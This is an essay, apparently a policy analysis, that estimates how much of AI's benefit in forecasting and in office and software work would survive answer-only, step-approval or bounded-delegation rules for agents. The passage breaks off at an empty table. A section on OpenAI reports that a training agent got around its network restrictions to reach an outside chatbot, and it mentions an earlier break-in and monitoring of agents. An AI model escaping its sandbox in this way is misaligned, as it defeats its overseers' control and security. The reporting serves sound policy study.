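Suppose a fruit grower can heat her orchard for C = 10 a day, and loses L = 100 if frost comes while the heaters are off. When the probability of frost is p, leaving the heaters off costs her pL on average, and running them always costs C. She should therefore run the heaters when pL is more than C, that is, when p is more than C/L, which here is 10 percent. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule.

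Frost comes on 20 percent of days in her season. Without a forecast, she can't tell which days those will be, so she runs the heaters every day and pays 10 a day. Never running them would cost an average of 20 a day. With a perfect forecast, she runs them only on frost days and pays an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 a day. The forecast is worth 8 a day, and she can easily switch the heaters on herself.

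Real forecasts are worth less than perfect ones. Suppose a forecast catches 90 percent of frosts and gives a false alarm on 10 percent of frost-free days. Over 100 days she heats on 18 frost days and 8 frost-free days, which costs 260, and loses 200 to the two frosts it misses. The total is 460, or 4.6 a day, so the forecast saves her 5.4 a day, which is 68 percent of the 8 a perfect forecast would save. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, calls this fraction the relative value of a forecast.

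The same forecast can be useful to one person and useless to another. In Richardson's example, a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead gave users whose C/L was about 0.3 up to 40 percent of the value of a perfect forecast, but gave nothing to those above 0.6 or below 0.2. Probabilities helped a much wider range of users, because each could act at their own threshold. But the probabilities have to be accurate near that threshold. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) calls the match between expected and actual costs decision calibration. If the forecast gives 8 percent on days when the true risk is 15 percent, the grower leaves the heaters off and loses an average of 15 a day, when heating would have cost 10.

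Low thresholds also mean many false alarms. Richardson cites a C/L of 0.125 for gritting winter roads, so a highway agency should send out its trucks even when the chance of ice is only 13 percent. On such nights most trips will be unnecessary, and people may stop responding to the warnings. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate q to the rule, so that a warning costs qC + (1 − q)pL on average. If the grower gets perfect forecasts but acts on only nine warnings in ten, she pays 3.8 a day and keeps 78 percent of the value. If she acts on half of them, she pays 11 a day, which is worse than leaving the heaters on all season. An automatic switch, which is hardly an autonomous agent, would avoid this loss.

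### Weather models now in operation

A traditional weather model solves the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. An AI model learns from decades of records how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next, and once trained, it runs much faster. It only produces a forecast, so all three rules allow it.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its AI model AIFS into operation in February 2025. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5 to 15 percent lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. For rain, the improvement amounts to half a day to a day of extra warning. AIFS also places tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimates their strength. It uses a 31-kilometer grid, compared with 9 kilometers for the physics-based model. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive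 feedback* calls the physics-based model indispensable for fine detail.

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in live operations in 2025. That season, Google DeepMind's model predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly better than the center's official forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead, according to Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*. By early September 2026, its lead in track forecasts five days ahead had reached as much as 30 percent, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), but it only matched the official forecast on storm intensity.

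The center's forecasters still make its forecasts steadier. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its successive forecasts jumped back and forth while the official forecast moved gradually east. The center accepts slightly larger errors in return for consistency because officials can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours. Software could also smooth out the jumps, so this is a weak argument that people are better at forecasting. But an evacuation takes days, and a person has plenty of time to decide on one.

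The largest measured use is in India, where in 2025 the government sent 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon would reach them, up to four weeks ahead. University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* explains that researchers tested seven models on nearly 60 past monsoons, then blended the best two with historical rainfall records. In 2025 the rains arrived early in the south and then stalled for almost three weeks, which the blended forecast predicted. Human Progress' *AI could dramatically improve weather forecasting* cites a survey in which about a quarter of the farmers said they had changed their plans.

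Michael Kremer, a Nobel-winning economist who co-directs the initiative behind the forecasts, says the program likely generates more than $100 for farmers per dollar the government spends. This estimate comes from someone involved in the project and isn't based on measured harvests. In *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, the plant physiologist Arun Shanker warns that if a wrong forecast leads farmers to sow too early, they may lose their seedlings and have to sow again.

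*Fatal Errors*, an economics paper, estimates that making US forecasts 50 percent more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year by letting people prepare for heat and cold. If the benefit were proportional, a 10 percent improvement, about what AIFS achieved over ECMWF's older model, would save roughly 440. This calculation is crude, since the two accuracy measures differ and the benefit probably isn't proportional. Still, people would save these lives through ordinary precautions like staying indoors, which don't require an agent.

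Agents wouldn't overcome the limits of the forecasts either. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) calculates the relative value of one AI system's forecasts of unusually strong wind. Even a day ahead, the best-placed users got 34 percent of the value of a perfect forecast, and from day seven no users got any.

### Forecasts of world events

No equations describe elections, wars and oil prices the way they describe the atmosphere, so forecasters have to read widely and use judgment. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal tournament on such questions. On September 5, 2026, an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent under 150 hours and a couple of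 thousand dollars on it.

This happened faster than forecasters expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published during the summer cup, reported that forecasters on the platform had later given a bot only a 15 percent chance of winning it. One cup is weak evidence, though, because it has about fifty questions, luck matters a great deal, and humans had taken the top two places in the spring. The entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions look only a few months ahead.

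ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched them. The economist Tim Harford, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, gives the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI, 62.8 for the public and just over 61 for ordinary language models. On this scale, always guessing even odds scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

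Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity claim because the superforecasters' scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AIs keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. *The copier line* (Dominus 2026) examined the ForecastBench questions that come with a prediction market's current price. After correcting for the number of tests, it found that none of the 527 human and AI forecasters beat that price. On such questions, a person might do as well by looking up the market price.

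But most decisions have no market, and for them the exact ranking matters less than the price of a forecast. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters costs upwards of $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An AI slightly worse than a superforecaster would still be a large gain for a city council that could never have afforded to hire superforecasters.

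The council would also want to know what its own decision would change. That takes a conditional forecast, such as "How much would traffic fall if we charged for parking?", rather than an ordinary one, such as "Will traffic fall next year?" The grower doesn't need a conditional forecast because she already knows what heaters do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, the AIs did significantly worse on them. Experts now expect gradual improvement but still think superforecasters are ahead.

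### Which rule the event forecasters meet

Astral Codex Ten's author asked FutureSearch's system, which came fifth in the September cup, how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7 percent and cited 212 sources. The run cost $8. Preseen's competing AI answered 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent. Preseen's agent does similar research. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question.

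These systems only read, but they choose what to read next without asking anyone. A strict answer-only rule would therefore bar them. The bounded-delegation rule easily allows them, because a person sets the question and the work ends with a number. Under the step-approval rule, someone who took ten seconds to approve each of 212 sources would spend 35 minutes on a forecast that otherwise takes five. That would be tedious, but still far quicker than waiting a week for superforecasters.

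Under the answer-only rule, ordinary code could still collect a fixed set of news articles and send them to a model in one question. Metaculus estimated that scaffolds gave specialized forecasters an advantage equal to about nine months of progress in the underlying models, and Astral Codex Ten more recently put their lead at about six months. Under the assumptions used for the one-year delay in science, a delay of six to nine months would leave 86 to 90 percent of the benefit. The loss would be larger if the general models in those comparisons were also searching the web, and smaller if the scaffolds help mostly by averaging several models' answers, which the answer-only rule allows. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that researchers often haven't separated these causes.

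### Decisions too fast or too many for a person

The grower's forecast was worth 8 a day. If C were 10 cents and L a dollar, a perfect forecast would be worth 8 cents, which someone paid $30 an hour earns in about ten seconds. When the stakes are low enough, a forecast is worth less than the time a person spends acting on it.

Card fraud is the clearest case. Suppose a bank handles 10 million payments a day. If a person spent 30 seconds on each, the bank would need more than 10,000 full-time staff, and customers would have to wait at the till. If blocking a genuine payment costs the bank $3 in customer annoyance and a fraud costs it $60, the cost-loss rule is to block whenever the probability of fraud is above 5 percent, a rule a computer can apply with one line of code.

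Electricity grids have a similar problem with speed. Supply has to match demand from second to second, and when a large power station fails, other sources have to respond before anyone could read a warning. Automatic controllers did this long before modern AI. But forecasts of tomorrow's wind and demand give operators hours to decide which power stations to run.

The fraud filter and the grid controller are narrow automatic controls. The filter compares a probability with a threshold set by a person and takes one of two actions. It can't contact the customer, look through her other accounts or change the threshold. An agent told to "reduce fraud" could do all three if it had access. Read literally, the answer-only rule also bars the filter, because no person carries out the block. The bank could ask a model to write a fixed scoring formula and let ordinary code apply it, but the formula would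 miss new kinds of fraud until someone updated it. Lawmakers could avoid most of this loss by exempting controls that have a fixed list of actions and a threshold set by people.

Defense against cyberattack fits this exemption less well. If an intruder's software takes over a new machine every minute and an analyst needs 20 minutes to respond to an alarm, the intruder will have 20 machines by then. A narrow control could disconnect the first machine automatically, but tracing the intruder means reading logs, forming a theory and choosing the next step, which is an agent's work. The bounded-delegation rule would allow an agent to contain one intrusion with fixed tools, but it would bar a standing order to keep the whole network safe, which a defender might well want to give.

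Financial trading also involves too many decisions for a person to make, and companies are already selling forecasts for it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. It also reports that one of Preseen's founders used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Like much trading profit, that money came mostly from other traders. More accurate market prices have some public value, but a restriction that stopped such betting would still eliminate far less than $1.9 million of benefit.

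### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts affect the outcome once people hear them. Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of failing if a respected forecaster publishes "10 percent", but a 98 percent chance if the forecaster publishes "98 percent", because depositors would rush to withdraw their money. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second would get a better average score because it is more certain. Rewarding a system for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore encourage it to publish "98 percent" and probably ruin the bank. The training rule for the Scientist AI Predictor is designed to remove that incentive, but someone still has to decide what to publish. In such cases, a slower human decision may be worth more than an automatic one.

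### What each rule keeps

The table groups forecasts by the decisions they serve. Its figures, like the earlier shares, are judgments. The exemption in the second column is the one for narrow automatic controls. Decisions too fast or too numerous for a person have a weight of 20 percent in the first row of totals and 50 percent in the second.

| Kind of forecast | Answer-only | Answer-only with exemption | Step-approval | Bounded-delegation |
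|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and other forecasts for slow decisions | 80–95% | 80–95% | 85–95% | 95–100% |
| World events that take research | 60–90% | 60–90% | 80–95% | 95–100% |
| Decisions too fast or too many for a person | 10–30% | 60–85% | 10–30% | 80–100% |
| Total, weighted 60/20/20 | 62–81% | 72–92% | 69–82% | 92–100% |
| Total, weighted 35/15/50 | 42–62% | 67–89% | 47–63% | 88–100% |

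The answer-only rule keeps roughly 40 to 80 percent of the benefit of forecasting, and the exemption raises that to between 67 and 92 percent. The step-approval rule keeps about 47 to 82 percent, because a person can't carry out or approve ten million actions a day. The bounded-delegation rule keeps 88 percent or more.

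## Office and software work: measure what delegation adds

Office and software work suits agents better than science, medicine or forecasting does. Nearly every step happens on a computer, so the work doesn't have to wait for a furnace or a clinical trial, and a person can often tell within an hour whether the result is any good. If restricting agents removes most of the benefit of AI in any field, it probably does so in this one.

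The benefit forgone without agents is the difference between an office whose staff delegate whole tasks to AI and one whose staff ask AI questions and carry out the answers themselves. Most studies don't measure this difference because they compare people who use AI with people who don't. Records of how people use AI are the weakest evidence about it, what people pay for agents is slightly better, and measured output is better still. The best evidence would come from a company that took agents away from its staff and changed nothing else, but companies have done this only partially or briefly.

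### One prompt or thirteen

In June 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index compared Claude Code sessions with conversations in Anthropic's chat product and in Cowork, which, like Claude Code, can work alone for hours. An AI classifier scored how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions scored higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output, and 0.37 points higher on average.

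About a third of that gap arose because people use Claude Code for different things, and the other two-thirds because they delegated more of the work on the same tasks. The median blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code sessions also run on stronger models more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points when comparing only conversations that used Sonnet.

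The blog posts are close to the right comparison for the estimate, because the task is the same and mainly the amount of delegation differs. If each round takes two minutes, delegation saves 24 minutes per post. But nobody measured whether the posts were equally good, or how long the writers spent editing them afterwards. People who go 13 rounds may also care more about what the post says than people who send one prompt. The comparison group includes Cowork users, who are themselves using an agent, so the difference between delegating and merely asking could be larger than 0.37 points.

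Earlier editions of the index sort conversations into augmentation, where the user learns, gets feedback or works on something with Claude, and automation, where Claude completes a task with little input. On Claude.ai, the chat site, automation made up 41 percent of conversations in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). That share rose to about 49 percent in August, overtaking augmentation, and fell to 45 percent in November. By February 2026, augmentation had edged up again on the chat site, and automation had fallen sharply in traffic from customers' own programs (Anthropic, 2026).

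The automation share doesn't measure how much work needs agents. The index counts "translate this document" as automation, yet a predictor can do that in one answer and all three rules allow it. Coding was also moving from the chat site to Claude Code, so the chat figures miss much of it, and the fall in the share since August doesn't mean that people gave up on delegation.

People who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over a task outright, and about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap in success was still about 4 points among people doing similar tasks with the same models. Claude judged which conversations succeeded, though, and people who got nothing out of it had presumably stopped using it before six months. Still, experienced users of the chat site don't seem to be moving steadily toward full delegation.

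### A typical coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four prompts, and each prompt led to around ten actions.

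That makes about 40 actions, which allows a rough comparison of the rules. Only the number of actions comes from Anthropic, and the times that follow are invented. Suppose a session replaces two hours of an engineer's work. If she spends three minutes on each of four prompts and 12 minutes reading the result, she spends 24 minutes and saves 96. Under the answer-only rule, Claude still writes the code, but she has to carry out the 40 actions. At a minute each, she spends 64 minutes and saves 56, which is 58 percent of what delegation saved. At 90 seconds each, she saves 36 minutes, or 38 percent. Under the step-approval rule, if each approval takes her 30 seconds, she saves 76 minutes, or 79 percent, but she can't do much else while Claude works.

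The bounded-delegation rule would allow nearly all of these sessions as they are, since a person sets the goal and comes back every ten actions or so. But the sample makes the rule look better than it should because it leaves out sessions that people start and then don't steer. Anthropic says this non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, and it is where agents are most likely to work without anyone watching.

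Agents also do more per prompt for people who know the subject. When Claude rated a user as an expert at the task, each prompt led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, more than twice as often as novices' sessions. Expertise in the subject mattered more than a background in programming. An agent that needs a knowledgeable person to direct it is not yet the "virtual employee" that companies hope to build.

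People are also more involved in work from higher-paid occupations. In chat and Cowork, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn on these tasks as on tasks from lower-paid occupations, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. Those extra turns might disappear as agents improve, or they might be what makes the work valuable, as when a marketing manager looks at a campaign plan and realizes she wants something else.

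### What customers pay

Advocates of agents most readily cite revenue as evidence. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*) and was near $70 billion in late September 2026, according to unnamed sources (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to a single source (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

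These totals include chat subscriptions, so they don't measure how much customers pay for agents. Agents probably account for much of the recent growth. The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* reports that agentic tools have tripled companies' AI bills even though the price per token, the small unit of text that developers charge for, has fallen sharply. The heaviest spenders pay $7,500 per employee per month.

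But much of what they buy is computation, and its price changes for reasons unrelated to its value. The Financial Times article *‘We created a monster’* reports that the software company Workato's spending rose sevenfold on the first day after Anthropic switched it from a flat subscription to charging by the token. The productivity of its 1,300 employees can't have risen that much in a day. Spending can also understate use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimates that he uses about $1,000 of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI, on individual plans that cost him $100 each.

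Some of the spending bought nothing useful. Amazon told its staff to stop using AI for its own sake after engineers started running agents to climb an internal leaderboard. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect usage figures to a result such as 25 percent more useful features for customers.

The revenue figures show that many companies expect agents to be worth a lot. Some of those companies are experimenting, and some may be paying for fear of falling behind competitors. Even a company that has judged the value correctly may be paying for a gain that comes at a rival's expense, as with trading profits.

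### More code, slightly more software

Studies of output avoid these problems, but their results depend heavily on which output they count. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, rose to 2.09 times the baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but raised releases, the finished versions that reach users, by only 30 percent.

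A large gain in coding speed can produce only a small gain in releases. Suppose a release used to take 100 hours of work, 36 of them spent coding and 64 on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and coordinating. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the coding takes 13 hours and the release takes 77. The same team can then make 30 percent more releases.

On those assumptions, slower tools would also capture a good part of the gain. If answer-only AI doubled coding speed, a release would take 82 hours and the team would make 22 percent more releases, which is 73 percent of the agents' gain. If it made coding 1.5 times as fast, the team would get 45 percent of the agents' gain. The answer-only rule would therefore lose a much smaller share of the finished software than of the code. This would no longer be true if agents learned to do the other 64 hours of work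 too.

Anthropic has studied its own staff, who use agents more than almost anyone. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new AI tools. Following the same people over time is better than comparing enthusiasts with skeptics, but an employee may adopt a new tool just as her workload grows. The models also improved over the same period, which would have made chat more useful too.

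The same study identifies human attention as the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents wrote. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend about 80 percent of session time waiting for a person, and that sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent of the total in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. If the six agent hours include that waiting, they amount to little more than one hour of actual work.

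These findings help the objection, because a rule that adds human checks uses up time these employees are already short of. If a rule made them read everything, they would have 20 hours left in a 40-hour week for their own work. But the findings also suggest that agents deliver less than their hours imply, since people already have to direct them and check the results when no law requires it. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, and that even this work was supervised. People and AI did most of the rest together. In a 2025 company survey, most Anthropic staff said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, according to notes on *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. The trend is clearly upward, though Anthropic's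 staff are among the best placed in the world to use agents.

Elsewhere the gains are harder to find in company accounts. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of large companies expanding their use of agents rose from 27 to 40 percent. But the survey counts companies that report an effect and doesn't measure how large it was. When every company in an industry becomes more efficient, competition may also pass the gains on to customers as lower prices.

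Asking people whether AI helps them is less reliable. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 86 percent reported gains in speed. But in a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. The 19 percent figure is out of date because AI tools are far better now, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

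### Software that no longer needs the AI

Some of what companies call automation would still be possible under the answer-only rule. In November 2026 Anthropic published interviews with 58 customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. Head Topics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* reports that the companies more often described the value of AI as extra output or better service than as lower costs. Of 100 internal programs that customers had built with AI, 80 automated manual work and 20 replaced existing software.

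Suppose a bookkeeper spends five hours a week copying figures from invoices into a ledger. She can ask a model for a program that does this, spend an afternoon correcting it, and run it every week. If the invoices all use the same layout, she won't need the model again, and she keeps nearly all of the saving under every rule. An agent would also have saved her the afternoon, but only once, whereas the program saves her time every week.

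A fixed program helps less when the inputs vary. If every supplier uses a different layout, the program has to send each invoice to the model. Under a strict answer-only rule, a person then has to approve or enter each result, though she could probably do so in batches. If suppliers also dispute invoices by email, somebody has to read each message, look up the order and decide what to say, which an agent could do but a fixed program can't.

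### Companies that cut back

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget by April and then limited employees to $1,500 a month in tokens for each tool. According to Bloomberg, as quoted by Willison, the limit applies only to agentic coding software such as Cursor and Claude Code. Walmart also capped the use of its internal agent.

Companies don't set such caps at random, and a cap removes the least valuable use first, so the caps don't show how much value a ban would remove. An engineer who used $2,500 of tokens a month would lose the last $1,000, and she would presumably give up the agents she cared about least. The spending Uber still allowed is more informative. Two tools at the limit come to $36,000 a year, which Willison calculates is about 11 percent of the median pay package of Uber's US software engineers. Since the cap left other AI tools alone, this is roughly the most Uber was willing to pay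 for what coding agents add to ordinary AI answers. If Uber judged well, agents add at least 11 percent to the value of an engineer who uses the full allowance, though Macdonald's remark suggests that Uber isn't sure.

Other companies tried to save money by steering staff toward cheaper models. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, which drew on conversations with developers at 15 businesses, describes a large software company that set its coding tool to use a cheaper model by default. Workato's chief information officer also encouraged staff to use older, cheaper models. None of these companies made its engineers go back to using a chat window. They seem to value delegation more than the difference between a good model and the best one, at least for routine coding.

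Some companies have gone further and taken decisions away from their agents. Exame (2026) describes two ways of doing this. A company may demote the agent to an assistant that suggests actions and leaves the decision to a person, which is close to the answer-only rule. Or it may keep the agent on closed tasks, such as sorting internal support requests, which is close to bounded delegation. Exame names no company that did either and gives no figure for what the company lost by doing so. Gartner (2026) predicts that 40 percent of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027 because of failures that they discover only after something goes wrong. Gartner is a consultancy that sells advice on avoiding such failures.

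Even a count of real demotions would be hard to interpret. A company usually demotes an agent because it has caused trouble, for example by telling hundreds of customers the wrong refund rule. The company is better off without the agent for that task, so the forgone benefit is negative. Agents that work well stay in place, so demotions don't show what would be lost if a ban removed them too.

Few companies seem to want fully autonomous agents. When Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers responsible for business software in mid-2025, 75 percent said they were piloting or deploying some form of agent, or already had, but only 15 percent were considering fully autonomous ones. The survey is more than a year old, and agents have become much more capable since.

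### OpenAI's eleven days

The closest thing to a withdrawal experiment happened at OpenAI. On September 20, 2026, an agent that was supposed to be working offline got around its network restrictions during training and sent requests to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. For those models, the pause resembled an answer-only rule but was stricter, because it also stopped training.

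The pause ended on October 1. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had used the time to tighten its security, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that it also resumed using these models internally. OpenAI has not published an estimate of what the 11 days cost. After an earlier summer pause, which followed its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure.

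An eleven-day pause is too short to show much about the value of agents. Researchers can spend that time on analysis and writing they had put off, but under a permanent rule they would run out of such work. The pause also affected research at one of the companies that use agents most, so we can learn little from it about an accounting department. Although OpenAI was worried enough about agents to stop using them for most purposes, it still relied on them to find out whether it was safe to start again. It tested its repairs by sending teams of agents to break out of the restricted environments, and they found flaws that nobody had known about.

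OpenAI has resumed training after its pause, but it now trains its most advanced models without internet access and intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. If its next models are worse than competitors' at dealing with live websites, that would be some evidence of how much practice in live settings helps.

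OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system for agents, which raises an alert when a model appears to be crossing a security boundary, adds 20 percent to the computing it watches, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August. If the same proportion held for the Uber engineer who spends $36,000 a year, monitoring would cost $7,200, or about 2 percent of her pay, far less than having her approve every action. Somebody would still have to respond to the alerts, but a bounded-delegation rule that required such monitoring would lose little of the benefit.

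### The share that each rule keeps

The table divides office and software work into four kinds, with shares judged on the same basis as before. For limited tasks, the answer-only and step-approval figures roughly follow the example of the 40-action session, but they extend lower because an engineer who delegates can also run several sessions at once.

| Kind of work | Answer-only | Step-approval | Bounded-delegation |
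|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, drafts and analysis | 80–95% | 80–95% | 95–100% |
| Routine work that a program written by AI can take over | 60–85% | 65–90% | 95–100% |
| Limited tasks of many steps, such as fixing a fault | 25–60% | 40–75% | 90–100% |
| Open-ended responsibilities, such as running customer service | 5–25% | 10–40% | 40–80% |
| Total, weighted 35/15/40/10 | 48–73% | 55–81% | 88–98% |
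| Total, weighted 15/10/35/40 | 29–54% | 37–66% | 71–92% |

The first set of weights describes work as people do it with AI now. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, said that no occupation in the US Labor Department's classification had all of its tasks handled by Claude, and that complex work still depended on people to direct the systems and catch their errors. Open-ended responsibilities therefore get only 10 percent of the weight. The second set supposes that agents learn to carry such responsibilities for months, as the companies that promise virtual employees expect. Open-ended responsibilities would then be the largest source of value.

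The answer-only rule keeps about 29 to 73 percent of the benefit, the step-approval rule 37 to 81 percent, and bounded delegation 71 to 98 percent. The range for bounded delegation is wider here than in medicine or forecasting because of the last kind of work. A manager could divide customer service into limited tasks, such as answering today's messages, and give the agent a new one each morning, losing little more than the few minutes this takes her. But the work would be hard to divide into daily tasks if the agent also had to notice a change in what customers complain about, propose a new refund policy and test it over three months.

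For office and software work, the objection is strong against the two stricter rules. With present agents, the answer-only rule may or may not keep half of the benefit, and it probably won't if agents become able to run whole functions of a company. The claim that people can have most of the benefits without agents is true here only if "without agents" still allows AI to finish a limited task by itself.

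LawZero's training rule would probably reduce the bounded-delegation share the most, because agents doing office work depend far more on practice in live settings than answer-only systems do.

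## Calculate the cost of keeping a person at each step

Requiring a person at every step can sacrifice very little of AI's benefit or most of it, depending mainly on how long it takes to check a step compared with doing it by hand. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) provides an economic model for calculating the cost. It treats a job as a fixed sequence of steps and finds the cheapest way to divide them between people and AI.

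### One check for several steps

In the model, a step is *manual* if a person does it without AI. It is *augmented* if AI does it and a person checks the output, and *automated* if AI does it and nobody looks at the output before the next step begins. An AI chain is a run of automated steps that ends with an augmented step.

The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. She could define the question and present the report herself, and give AI the three steps in between in one request. She would then read the report without separately checking the data or the analysis.

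The model measures cost in the person's time:

- A manual step costs t_M, the time it takes by hand.
- An augmented step costs t_A / q, where t_A is the time she spends on one attempt and q is the probability that AI succeeds.
- A chain costs t_A / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ), where t_A is the time for one attempt at its last step.

The time t_A covers both writing the request and checking the result. Dividing by q accounts for failures. If AI succeeds half the time, she needs two attempts on average. A chain fails if any step fails, and AI then has to redo the whole chain. Adding a step therefore lowers the chance of success but doesn't add a check.

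Checking every step corresponds to the step-approval rule, while a chain needs bounded delegation. One check in this model may represent several approvals, because a step is larger than a single action such as opening a file. For example, writing the request in one minute and giving ten half-minute approvals would take six minutes.

### A simplified example

In this simplified example with invented numbers, an analyst reclaims money from suppliers who overcharged her company. She finds the invoices, looks up the contract prices, calculates the overcharges, subtracts earlier refunds and drafts a claim letter. Each of the five steps takes 30 minutes by hand, so a letter takes 150 minutes. AI succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time, and a check takes 6 minutes.

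If she checks every step, each one takes 6 / 0.95, or 6.3 minutes, and the letter takes 31.6 minutes. If she checks only the finished letter, the chance that all five steps are right is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, and the letter takes 6 / 0.77, or 7.8 minutes. Checking every step saves 118 of the 150 minutes a letter used to take, which is 83 percent of the 142 minutes saved by checking only the finished letter. But in 150 minutes she can produce 4.75 letters if she checks every step and 19.3 if she checks only the finished letter.

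A supporter of the rule can therefore say that it keeps 83 percent of the benefit, and an opponent can say that it cuts each worker's output by three-quarters. Both are correct, and which figure to use depends on how much more of the work is worth doing. If the company has 100 suppliers to review each year, the letters take 250 hours by hand, 53 with step approval and 13 with the chain. The rule then adds 40 hours of work a year, and the company has no use for the 1,900 letters that the chain could produce in 250 hours. If there were an unlimited supply of equally valuable claims, the extra output would matter. Step approval adds 3.75 letters for every 18.3 that the chain adds, so it would keep only 20 percent of the benefit.

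That 20 percent also holds only if the analyst does nothing else. If each claim also needs 150 minutes of phone calls that AI can't make, a claim takes 300 minutes without AI, 182 with step approval and 158 with the chain. Output rises to 1.65 times its level without AI under step approval and 1.90 times with the chain, so step approval keeps 72 percent of the chain's extra output even if the supply of claims is unlimited.

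The model leaves out time spent waiting for a person. Suppose AI needs 10 minutes for each step and the analyst takes 45 minutes to get to each check. A letter would then take about 5.4 hours from start to finish with step approval and 2.2 hours with the chain. She can work on other claims while she waits, so the delay matters mostly when somebody needs the result quickly. Some decisions, such as approving card payments, must be made too quickly for any arrangement of human checks.

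### Less reliable AI and longer checks

The chain's advantage depends on reliable AI and a short final check. The table shows the analyst's minutes per letter at different levels of AI reliability and lengths of final check. The last column shows which placement of checks takes the least time.

| Chance that AI gets a step right | Time for a check at the end | Check every step | One check at the end | Cheapest arrangement |
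|---|---|---|---|---|
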